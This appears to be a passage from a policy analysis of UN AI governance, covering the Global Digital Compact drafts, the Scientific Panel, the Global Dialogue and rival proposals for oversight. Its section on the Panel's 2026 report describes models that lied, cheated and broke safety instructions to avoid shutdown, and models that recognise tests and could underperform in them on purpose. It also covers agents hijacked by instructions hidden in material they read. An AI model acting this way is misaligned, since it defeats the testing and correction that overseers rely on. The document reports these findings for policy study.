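The evidence for this step is much better. Both documents have the same six-month interval, which is unusual because the IPCC takes several years over each full assessment. The wording also matches. The interim report's first function is headed "Assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI". In revision 1, states promise to "assess the future directions and implications of AI and emerging technologies", and the adopted Compact keeps most of that phrase.

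In one paragraph of the zero draft, the co-facilitators also list what international governance should do, covering the same subjects in the same order as the interim report: promote scientific consensus, make rules compatible, harmonise safety standards and risk management, and build capacity. The list leaves out the report's last two functions, which dealt with incidents and emergencies and with holding states and companies to the rules. The nearest equivalent in the zero draft was "early warning", which had been dropped by May.

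Whoever drafted these passages almost certainly worked from the interim report. It most likely reached them through Gill's office, which ran the consultations on the Compact and housed the Advisory Body's secretariat. But the report was public, so the co-facilitators or any delegation could have introduced it into the drafting.

The Advisory Body's final report came out on 19 September, nearly two weeks after the date on the last draft of the Compact, so its more detailed plan for a panel could not have shaped the text. But some of the report's contents were known in advance. A draft of the report had leaked in July, and the adopted Compact includes a reference to the Advisory Body's recommendation for a global fund on AI.

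#### From the zero draft to the adopted text

States kept the panel but cut its instructions. Under the final text, the panel is to promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", using existing research networks. The adopted text drops even Revision 3's statement that the panel's work could inform the dialogue. States left the terms of reference to a later negotiation that two new co-facilitators would run.

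The United States had called new panels and funds premature. It did not stop the panel, but the version that states adopted dropped the zero draft's fixed reports, warning role and task of reaching consensus, which brought it much closer to American preferences. The public record does not show whether American diplomats asked for these cuts.

#### Two other tests of authorship

The Compact's drafters copied wording from the American-led resolution of March 2024. Revision 3 lists eleven stages in the life of a technology, from "pre-design" through "sale" and "procurement" to "decommissioning", and the resolution lists the same eleven in the same order. Such a long run of identical words is better evidence of copying than a similar idea would be. Both texts also use the phrase "non-military domain".

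The match shows where the words came from, but not which delegation wanted them in the Compact. Diplomats call wording that the Assembly has already adopted "agreed language". Anyone can propose it again, and few delegations will object to something they accepted months earlier. The United States could therefore have influenced the Compact's wording without having to win the same argument again.

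A proposal can match a later draft without having influenced it. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), a commentary by a non-profit that promotes an open internet, asked in April that the fifth objective refer only to AI, because the whole chapter was about AI. Revision 3 made exactly that change, but any careful reader of the chapter could have suggested it. The Internet Society also asked the co-facilitators to delete a commitment on cross-border data that it considered premature, which they did within three weeks. But it failed to keep the strong wording on internet shutdowns, which states weakened twice. The case for crediting FLI with the panel has the same weakness, and the match in wording is less close.

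### What the adopted Compact says about AI

#### Risk and safety

The Compact's broadest statement on risk is in its third paragraph, where states recognise that emerging technologies are creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". Nearly the same sentence opened the AI chapter in the zero draft. The co-facilitators moved it to the front in May, where it is more prominent but no longer specifically about AI.

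The AI chapter calls for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach". States write that they urgently need to assess AI's impact, opportunities and risks for sustainable development and for the well-being and rights of individuals. They commit to sharing the benefits and mitigating the risks in line with international law. This description is broad enough to include a disaster caused by advanced AI, since that would harm individuals, but it is more likely to make readers think of poverty, discrimination and rights.

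States also promise to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but they do not define the phrase in the chapter. Nor do they mention testing before release or reporting of incidents, both of which the Assembly had encouraged in a resolution adopted in March, six months earlier.

The most specific request to AI developers is in a different chapter, on false information. There, states call on companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models and to label or watermark their output. The harms they name are hate speech and discrimination.

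#### Standards

States call on standards organisations to work together on AI standards that are compatible with one another and "uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". This is the only place in the chapter where the word "safety" remains. The clause has no deadline and gives no UN body the job of judging the results. The co-facilitators' April draft used the word "harmonization", which implies a single set of standards. Later drafts replaced it with wording that lets different standards coexist.

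The Compact's wording on UNESCO's ethics standard loosened in a similar way. In the zero draft, states would "commit to adhere to" the UNESCO Recommendation, but in the final text they only take it into account.

#### Capacity-building and funding

Five of the chapter's fourteen paragraphs are mainly about helping countries build and use AI. States encourage partnerships to train people and widen access to AI models, data and computing power. They promise to support affordable computing and local data sets in developing countries. They favour open AI models but don't mention that open release also makes misuse harder to control.

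States promise no money, but they encourage investment, particularly from companies and philanthropists, and invite the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options for the Assembly to consider. The zero draft's $100 million fund would also have depended on voluntary contributions, so the figure was a target and not a pledge. Even so, poorer countries could have held richer ones to it had it stayed in the text.

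#### Connectivity

Closing digital divides is the Compact's first objective and AI governance is its fifth. States commit to connecting all people, schools and hospitals to the internet by 2030. At the time, 2.6 billion people were still offline.

The order of the objectives had not changed since April, so it reflects the co-facilitators' plan as much as any negotiated compromise. The AI chapter has fourteen paragraphs and the connectivity section has two. But those two paragraphs contain seven commitments with dates, while the only dates in the AI chapter concern procedure.

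#### What the Compact leaves out

- **Severe or catastrophic harm.** The Compact contains nothing on human extinction, loss of control, or AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. It does not treat advanced AI as a separate category, so the same clauses apply to a simple chatbot and to the most capable model in the world.
- **Limits on development.** States set no level of capability or computing power above which a developer would need permission, further tests or a pause.
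- **Military uses.** The commitments apply only outside the military domain. Revision 3 also removed a statement in the chapter on false information that manipulation could amplify risks to international peace and security.
- **Enforcement.** No body may inspect a laboratory, demand information from a company or penalise a state. Companies may endorse the Compact voluntarily.

### How the four accounts fare

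Setting the main earlier proposals beside the drafts separates the ideas that states cut from the ideas that never entered the text.

| Proposal | Earlier supporters | Zero draft | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on AI | Kemp and colleagues, FLI, Advisory Body | Yes | Yes, with fewer tasks |
| Inclusive dialogue on AI | Bletchley countries | Yes, with a safety focus | Yes, without one |
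| Leading role for the UN | G77, China | "Central" role | "Important" role |
| Preferential access to technology | G77 | Voluntary transfer | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
| Joint research on alignment | Guterres | No | No |
| Fund for research on existential risk | Guterres | No | No |
| Independent audits of advanced AI | Simon Institute | No | No |
| AI agency with inspectors | OpenAI's leaders | No | No |

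The co-facilitators never included the proposals most specific to advanced AI in a draft. States did remove milder clauses on a warning role, shared methods of assessment and a seat for safety institutes. Those clauses would have made the panel and the dialogue much more useful to anyone worried about severe harm.

This is weak evidence that safety groups led the change. Their clearest success is the panel, but even there they can show only that they had the idea early. They may still have made governments more willing to accept a panel, but the wording would not show it.

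The documentary evidence is strongest for the Secretariat's influence. The interim report came from a body that Guterres created, and the report's language survived every round of negotiation. However, the body's members were scientists, company employees and officials from many countries, so they share the credit. Guterres's own boldest ideas, on alignment and existential risk, were no more successful than OpenAI's.

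Governments also contributed a good deal. The zero draft's references to safety institutes and summits came from a process that Britain had started, and the final definitions borrow from the American resolution. After April, though, governments mostly reduced the AI chapter. The wording supports the view that they decided how strong the new bodies would be, but not that they thought of them.

The claim that development remained the main subject fits the Compact as a whole, from the order of its objectives to the space that the AI chapter gives to skills and computing. But it does not easily explain the scientific panel, which would have been of little use to a policy concerned only with access. The G77 had been asking for technology, training and an equal voice, none of which requires an assessment of AI's risks. The experts whom Guterres had appointed wanted a panel, and most governments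 could accept it because they had left so much about it undecided.

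## Did the new UN bodies take up the risks of advanced AI?

States took another eleven months to settle the terms for the two new bodies, which they had left open in the Compact. In 2026, the Scientific Panel's members wrote about loss of control at greater length than the Advisory Body had. This suggests that the alarm of 2023 had a lasting effect, because the panel answered to the governments that had cut most of the safety language from the Compact, and would otherwise probably have concentrated on access and skills. The governments that met in Geneva to discuss the panel's report found more common ground on access to AI.

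### The negotiation of resolution 79/325

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks. They consulted governments on 17 January and 19 February 2025 and other groups on 18 February, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They published a zero draft on 19 March.

That draft had a panel with two tiers. Guterres would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 (CADE, *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested filling the second tier with 40 member states and adding four working groups of technical experts, including one on AI capabilities and risks.

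In May the co-facilitators replaced the two tiers with a single panel of 40. A separate committee of 20 would choose the panel's members. Guterres would name ten of the committee's members, and a new body called the Plenary on AI would elect the other ten from governments' nominees, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Panel would report to the plenary twice a year. The plenary would presumably have given governments a standing forum on AI, but it appeared in only one draft. In the second revision, the Panel reported to the General Assembly instead, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

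The limit to non-military AI became stricter with each draft. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The third revision applied the limit to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and states adopted that wording.

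Plans for a follow-up among governments became weaker. Under the third revision, governments would have held consultations on a further resolution on AI governance. Under the fourth, they would have negotiated a declaration, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Under the adopted text, they will hold consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Such understandings have no fixed form or status, unlike a declaration, which states negotiate line by line and then adopt.

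This last change came late. On 17 July the two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent delegations what they called the final draft and gave them until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The Assembly adopted a different text on 26 August. It did so without a vote, according to the library record of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The drafts do not show who asked for the change.

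### What the Panel may and may not do

The Panel has to produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular themes. The UN General Assembly also set these rules:

- The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity.
- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members.
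- No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
- One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so.
- The UN supports the Panel from existing resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions if these are made public.

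The conflict-of-interest rule requires disclosure but does not disqualify anyone, so an employee of an AI company may serve if the nomination mentions the job.

The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies or study military AI. It also has no power to inspect a model or demand information from a developer, because its task is to analyse "existing research". It therefore depends on what companies choose to publish and what outside researchers can find out.

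In the zero draft, quoted by the International Chamber of Commerce in ICC (2025), the Panel was to assess the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI, but the adopted mandate leaves out "capabilities". A strict reading could have kept the Panel from studying severe risk, because that requires knowing what the most advanced systems can do. The Panel's members covered capabilities anyway, and did so first.

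### The members

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the Panel. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint Guterres's 40 choices. The United States objected, calling the selection "nontransparent" and refusing to cede authority over AI to international bodies. Six months earlier, it had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote.

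The Panel's members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most the rules allow. By the Panel's figures, China and the United States together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, but they have only a tenth of the Panel's seats.

The Panel first met in March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist known for her work on disinformation. Bengio is also the first-named author of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of advanced AI that began outside the UN before the Panel met. The Panel cites that report for several of its main points on safety, including its account of alignment and its view that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

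### The preliminary report of 1 July 2026

The scientific panel's report is the best evidence from the UN's new AI bodies that concern about advanced AI lasted. In its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that rapidly improving capabilities, without equally good ways of managing risk, "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Compact contains no comparable warning. The panel's members broadly agreed on the report, but none had to endorse every point.

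#### Deceptive behaviour

The Panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other AI agents about what it knows, plans or can do. It reports that researchers increasingly observe this in practice. Its main example is models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, and it specifies in the summary that laboratory systems had broken safety instructions to do this.

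They connect deception to a second finding, that some models may recognise when they are being tested. A model with both abilities could deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous skills, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. The tester might then wrongly conclude from the low score that the model was safe, which undermines the usual way of checking a model before release.

The Panel considers two partial remedies. Testers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, though this helps only if that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They can also train a second program to detect signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity. Independent testers could do this for closed models only if companies gave them deeper access.

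#### Loss of control

AI agents use software, run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Panel's members wrote that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. They argued that current oversight cannot manage this risk because it cannot reliably detect when a model is hiding its abilities or intentions.

The Panel says AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the Panel's members think systems able to outsmart people would be harder to control. They cite a benchmark of AI research tasks on which agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but did less well at eight-hour tasks. They consider such results a minimum because models have improved since the tests.

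This part of the report offers less evidence than its language suggests. The paragraph on loss of control cites no source, although the report's reference list has well over 300 entries. The Panel gives no estimate of how likely a serious loss of control is or when it might happen. On the economy, by contrast, it gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and explains why economists disagree. AI researchers also disagree about loss of control, but the Panel barely records this, although its mandate includes recording such disagreements. The report is therefore much better evidence that scientists from 37 countries accept the risk as real than of how large they think it is.

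#### Misuse

The Panel's strongest evidence of danger concerns hacking. It devotes a long case study to Mythos, an Anthropic model, and other recent systems that find flaws in software. These models found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in a video program that automated tools had missed, despite running the affected code five million times. Security fixes for the Firefox browser rose from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

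Defenders can use the same skill to repair software before criminals attack it. But agents can also be attacked. Attackers who hid instructions in material that coding agents read got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

The Panel was less certain about biological weapons, writing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous organisms but that the extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood". It also interpreted its mandate's military exclusion as covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technology in the military domain. The Panel can therefore study a terrorist's use of AI to cause a pandemic, but probably not a state's weapons programme, even though both might use the same model.

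#### The limits of evidence

The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time it exists. It gives several reasons why evidence on the most capable systems is poor. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products and decide which results to share. Models' training data may have included the answers to public tests, and many models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The Panel compares AI unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies check.

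Near the end, the members name seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment, misuse of biology and whether existing rules for AI work. Loss of control is not among them, which is puzzling because the members also wrote that science offers no guarantee that agents will obey instructions.

#### Advanced AI beside development and human rights

The Panel divides its detailed findings into seven domains.

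| Domain | Pages | Content on severe risk from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 27–30 | Models that detect tests; self-improving agents as a long-term prospect |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 31–32 | None |
| Economic implications | 33–34 | None |
| Security, systems and environment | 34–36 | Hacking, deception, loss of control, biological threats |
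| Human rights, information and democracy | 37–39 | Mass persuasion and surveillance, but not loss of control |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | 40–41 | None |
| Management, governance and reliability | 42–44 | Control of autonomous systems; misuse of openly released models |

Even the security domain also covers energy use and electronic waste. The preceding part sets out the Panel's main messages under eight headings, with a similar balance. Two headings concern the difficulty of testing and controlling advanced AI, four concern who has AI, who benefits and what poorer countries lack, and two concern public information and human rights.

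Development therefore takes up more of the report than safety does. The Panel's examples include an AI eye-screening programme that had reached over 600,000 people in India, and a translation tool that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. On human rights, it cites an estimate that people had used AI to make sexualised images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries. These harms have already happened, so researchers can count them, which they cannot do with a possible future catastrophe.

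The UN, however, presents the safety findings as the main message. On the web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the "central warning" is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

The members also came close to making recommendations, which they are not supposed to do. They wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that legal incentives for safer systems "are needed". They called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and the developers of the most capable models. This suggests that the ban on recommendations is loosely applied in practice, at least until a government objects.

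### What the co-chairs added

At the launch, Bengio and Ressa used stronger language than the Panel's report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on the text, which pushed it towards the centre, and that they had written it in about a month and a half.

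Bengio said that once AI is as good as the best human researchers, it might design a better AI, which would design a better one still. The report only touches on this scenario. Some people in AI companies thought it could be 18 months to two years away. Bengio took no position on the date but called the scenario plausible and said, "we're not ready". This was his own warning, and the Panel did not adopt the timescale.

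Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that the Panel had warned there were no guarantees AI would not cause catastrophic harm. This combines two separate warnings into a claim stronger than either. In the report, the Panel warned that there is no guarantee agents will follow instructions, and that poor risk management could lead to catastrophe.

Several reporters asked why the Panel had made no recommendations. One asked whether an international body should examine models before release, and another pointed out that decades of describing climate change had not stopped it. Bengio replied that scientists should establish facts and leave governments to debate what people want, because facts get distorted when the two mix. He cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example. Ressa thought neutrality made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

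Bengio said that states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty when the co-chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June.

### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July 2026

Attendance figures for the Dialogue differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. By either count, far more countries were represented than the 28 at Bletchley.

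The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting and organised it around four themes:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI;
- bridging the AI divide;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- human rights and human oversight.

The consultations beforehand had produced over 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This matches the earlier difference between the G77's statements and the advice of scientists and safety groups. But "safety" can mean anything from child protection to loss of control, so the ranking does not show how many respondents had advanced AI in mind.

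Guterres opened the meeting by warning the world not to "vibe-code" its future, a term for letting AI write software without checking it closely. He proposed a pledge on child safety and called for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. The American speaker, a White House science adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU's speaker wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

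#### How far governments discussed advanced AI

Severe risk was on the agenda. The Panel presented its report to the full meeting, and delegates spent nearly three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on the second day, according to the recording listed under the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. But the Assembly uses "safe, secure and trustworthy" very broadly, so the title is little guide to how much time delegates spent on loss of control.

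The outcome contains less on the risks of advanced AI. States could not adopt anything in Geneva because the mandate provides only for a summary by the co-chairs. It appeared in September. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes the first two: AI's promise for sustainable development and the persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills. The recurring themes in CADE's account are the AI divide, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation.

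Some participants had hoped for firmer results. The Global South Alliance (2026), a civil society coalition, had asked the meeting to agree on definitions of "AI red lines", uses of AI that no one should permit. The coalition was concerned with risks to human rights, democracy and society, though safety researchers also use the term for dangerous capabilities.

### Differing assessments

The most critical reading came from three international lawyers, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, whose *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared governments' published statements. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the G77 and China, and none to human rights in Japan's or Türkiye's. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all invoked human rights law. The lawyers also found very little in the statements about which forum might stop AI from becoming a risk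 to peace or security.

They did think governments might make real commitments on one subject, universal access to AI and the ability to set conditions on it. Their evidence supports the view that development remained the main subject, at least among governments. Delegations choose what to put in a short speech, and most could have mentioned the Panel's warnings without any downside.

People who work with civil society in developing countries were more positive. The *Civil Society Read Out Report* from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics and rights groups, credits the Dialogue with drawing "much-needed attention" to risks and inequalities amid the hype about development. Its main concerns are unequal power and the uneven spread of harm between North and South. The initiative had also gathered participants in Geneva with researchers from National Law University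 Delhi, and its *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) notes the strong presence of people from developing countries. For this group, taking part in the discussion was a large part of the achievement.

Experts convened by Brookings two weeks later were divided. Several thought the Panel had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building, and some saw the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. Both views can be right, since the first is mostly about the Panel and the second mostly about the Dialogue.

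In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, de Mooij describes both bodies as "firmly in place" and argues that they are most valuable together, with the Panel's work guiding the political talks. He also quotes the co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

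### The calendar for 2027

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By May 2027 | The Panel issues its next annual report |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York |
| Before the review | Governments consult on "common understandings" |
| September 2027 | High-level review of the Compact |

The President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs of the second Dialogue on 16 October 2026. They have a harder task than their predecessors because they must seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance instead of only summarising a discussion. The mandate does not require those priorities to include advanced AI.

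The Compact review is more likely to take place in September than in May, when Brookings places it alongside the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly assigned the review to its 82nd session, which begins in September. At the review, states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel members' terms run into 2029, but states have not scheduled a Dialogue after the New York meeting, even though it is supposed to be annual.

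## Can the UN coordinate governments on advanced AI?

Whether governments keep the Panel and the Dialogue after 2027 depends on what they want the UN to do about advanced AI, and they disagree about that more openly than they did in 2024. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both wanted governments to set safeguards, according to Borenstein and Peltz's Associated Press report, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026).

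Governments and experts have four main answers to the question of who should set them.

### The four answers

#### A UN agency with powers over advanced AI

In 2023 Guterres and OpenAI's leaders both favoured an agency modelled on the IAEA, before the Advisory Body decided against one. Supporters argue that a failure of advanced AI could harm people in countries that have no say over its makers. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told the Council in September that it was a danger states could not contain alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). If that is right, limits have to apply everywhere, and somebody outside the companies has to check compliance.

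Guterres now asks for something between an agency and a set of shared standards. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, he urged states to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted states to develop it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

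The 2025 World Internet Conference report, which Zeng Yi led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also gives the UN the central role. It argues that one country's rules can do little to constrain models and data that cross borders, and that no country can escape the effects.

#### A UN limited to science and discussion

Others think the UN should give every government the same evidence and a place to talk, and leave the rules to bodies with the necessary specialists and legal powers, such as national regulators, AI safety institutes and standards organisations. One of the experts Brookings convened in July 2026 compared the UN to the conductor of an orchestra, who coordinates players already on the stage. States have so far agreed to a similar role for the UN, since the Panel may not recommend policies and the Dialogue produces only a summary.

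#### Agreement first among those who build advanced AI

A handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems. An agreement among those countries would cover much of the danger, and they could reach it faster than the UN's 193 member governments. Britain has held this view since the Bletchley summit and now wants to act on it through the G20, the group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027.

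Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, set out a proposed "Manchester Compact" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November. It has four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
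- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Andy Burnham had already pitched Britain as an "honest broker" in September (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). His government is putting an international agreement ahead of a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The drawback is that Britain will be asking other countries to accept checks that it has not yet written into its own law.

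Some people in the AI industry want an agreement on how fast AI is developed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI research that AI itself carries out. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

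Most of Amodei's plan relies on national law, but it raises an international question because a company that waits 90 days gives foreign rivals that time to catch up or move further ahead. Companies cannot easily solve this by agreeing to slow down together, since such an agreement may break competition law unless a government requires or approves it.

#### National control without global governance

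The US government has argued since 2025 that countries should govern AI for themselves. At a Security Council debate that September, its representative rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda*. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to a US mission text quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. He told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to build a new global structure around it, and he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits.

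The argument for this position is serious. A national government has courts and investigators and answers to voters, while a UN body would depend on states for all its power. Rules that slow careful developers could also help careless ones.

The American approach combines voluntary rules with occasional intervention. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Brookings. But the administration also paused the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which left allies asking whether they could count on access to American systems. In September, President Trump had several executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, The Brussels Times reported.

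Russia's position is partly similar. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that states should decide on controls nationally and that any talks should be between governments and by consensus, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026).

### China's policy and the rival groups

China does not fit neatly into any of the four positions. It does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai, its likely headquarters.

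Chinese officials present the organisation as a way to help countries build their own AI, rather than as an exclusive club. Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and some said it was more about optics than commitments. The experts thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing models that anyone can download.

The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals. The group had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Thirty-four countries also joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

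China's group offers technology and training, much as its 2024 General Assembly resolution did, and the American group offers secure supply. Neither is chiefly about severe risk, and a government could join either without accepting any limit on advanced AI. Several of the experts feared that the two groups together would entrench a division of the world into blocs.

### What the nuclear, climate and aviation comparisons get right and wrong

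Researchers have proposed international AI institutions by the dozen. Maas and Villalobos surveyed 47 proposals in 2023 and sorted them by function, as Natorski describes:

- building scientific consensus;
- building political consensus and setting norms;
- coordinating policy and regulation;
- enforcing standards or restrictions;
- stabilising the situation and responding to emergencies;
- doing research jointly;
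- distributing benefits and access.

By 2026 the UN had a scientific panel on AI, a forum for political discussion and scattered work on access to AI. It had no institution to enforce rules on AI, respond to an AI emergency or run joint safety research. In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed four separate bodies for advanced AI, covering science, standards, access and safety. Keeping them separate is practical because a government that refuses inspectors can still join the scientific body.

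Most of these designs borrow from an existing organisation.

| Model | What it does | What fits advanced AI | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites and keeps account of nuclear material | The largest AI computing centres are few, expensive and hard to hide | A trained model is a file that people can copy |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published research | Governments that disagree on policy can work from the same evidence | Companies hold much of the evidence, and AI changes faster than the IPCC reports |
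| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards that national authorities apply | A failure in one country can hurt people in another | Engineers know how to certify an aircraft but not an advanced model |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Runs research that members pay for together | Sharing the cost opens research to countries that could not afford it alone | Publishing everything, as physicists do, could spread dangerous abilities |

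The IAEA's strictest rules apply to countries without nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, those countries must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. Under a similar arrangement for AI, almost every country except the United States and China would probably be subject to mandatory inspection. More encouragingly, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA when it began in 1957, so rivalry between the leading powers does not rule out a common agency.

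The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce each full assessment. The Panel reports annually, but by its own figures, the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. Each report is therefore two or three doublings out of date by the time the next one appears.

Aviation is the most useful comparison of the four. National authorities certify aircraft and airlines, and ICAO audits those authorities, so governments keep their own enforcement. The arrangement has force because airlines need to land in other countries, which can turn them away if they come from places with poor oversight. President Macron of France suggested a similar approach at Bridgetown. He wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 leaders and 11 AI industry figures had signed, as a condition of access to markets.

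For now, an aviation-style body could set rules for how developers behave, such as how they isolate a test or report an accident, but it could not honestly certify that a very capable model is safe. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter of 29 November that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend.

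### Whether anything works without the United States and China

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. Any limit on training would have to cover both countries to reach its main targets. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both countries.

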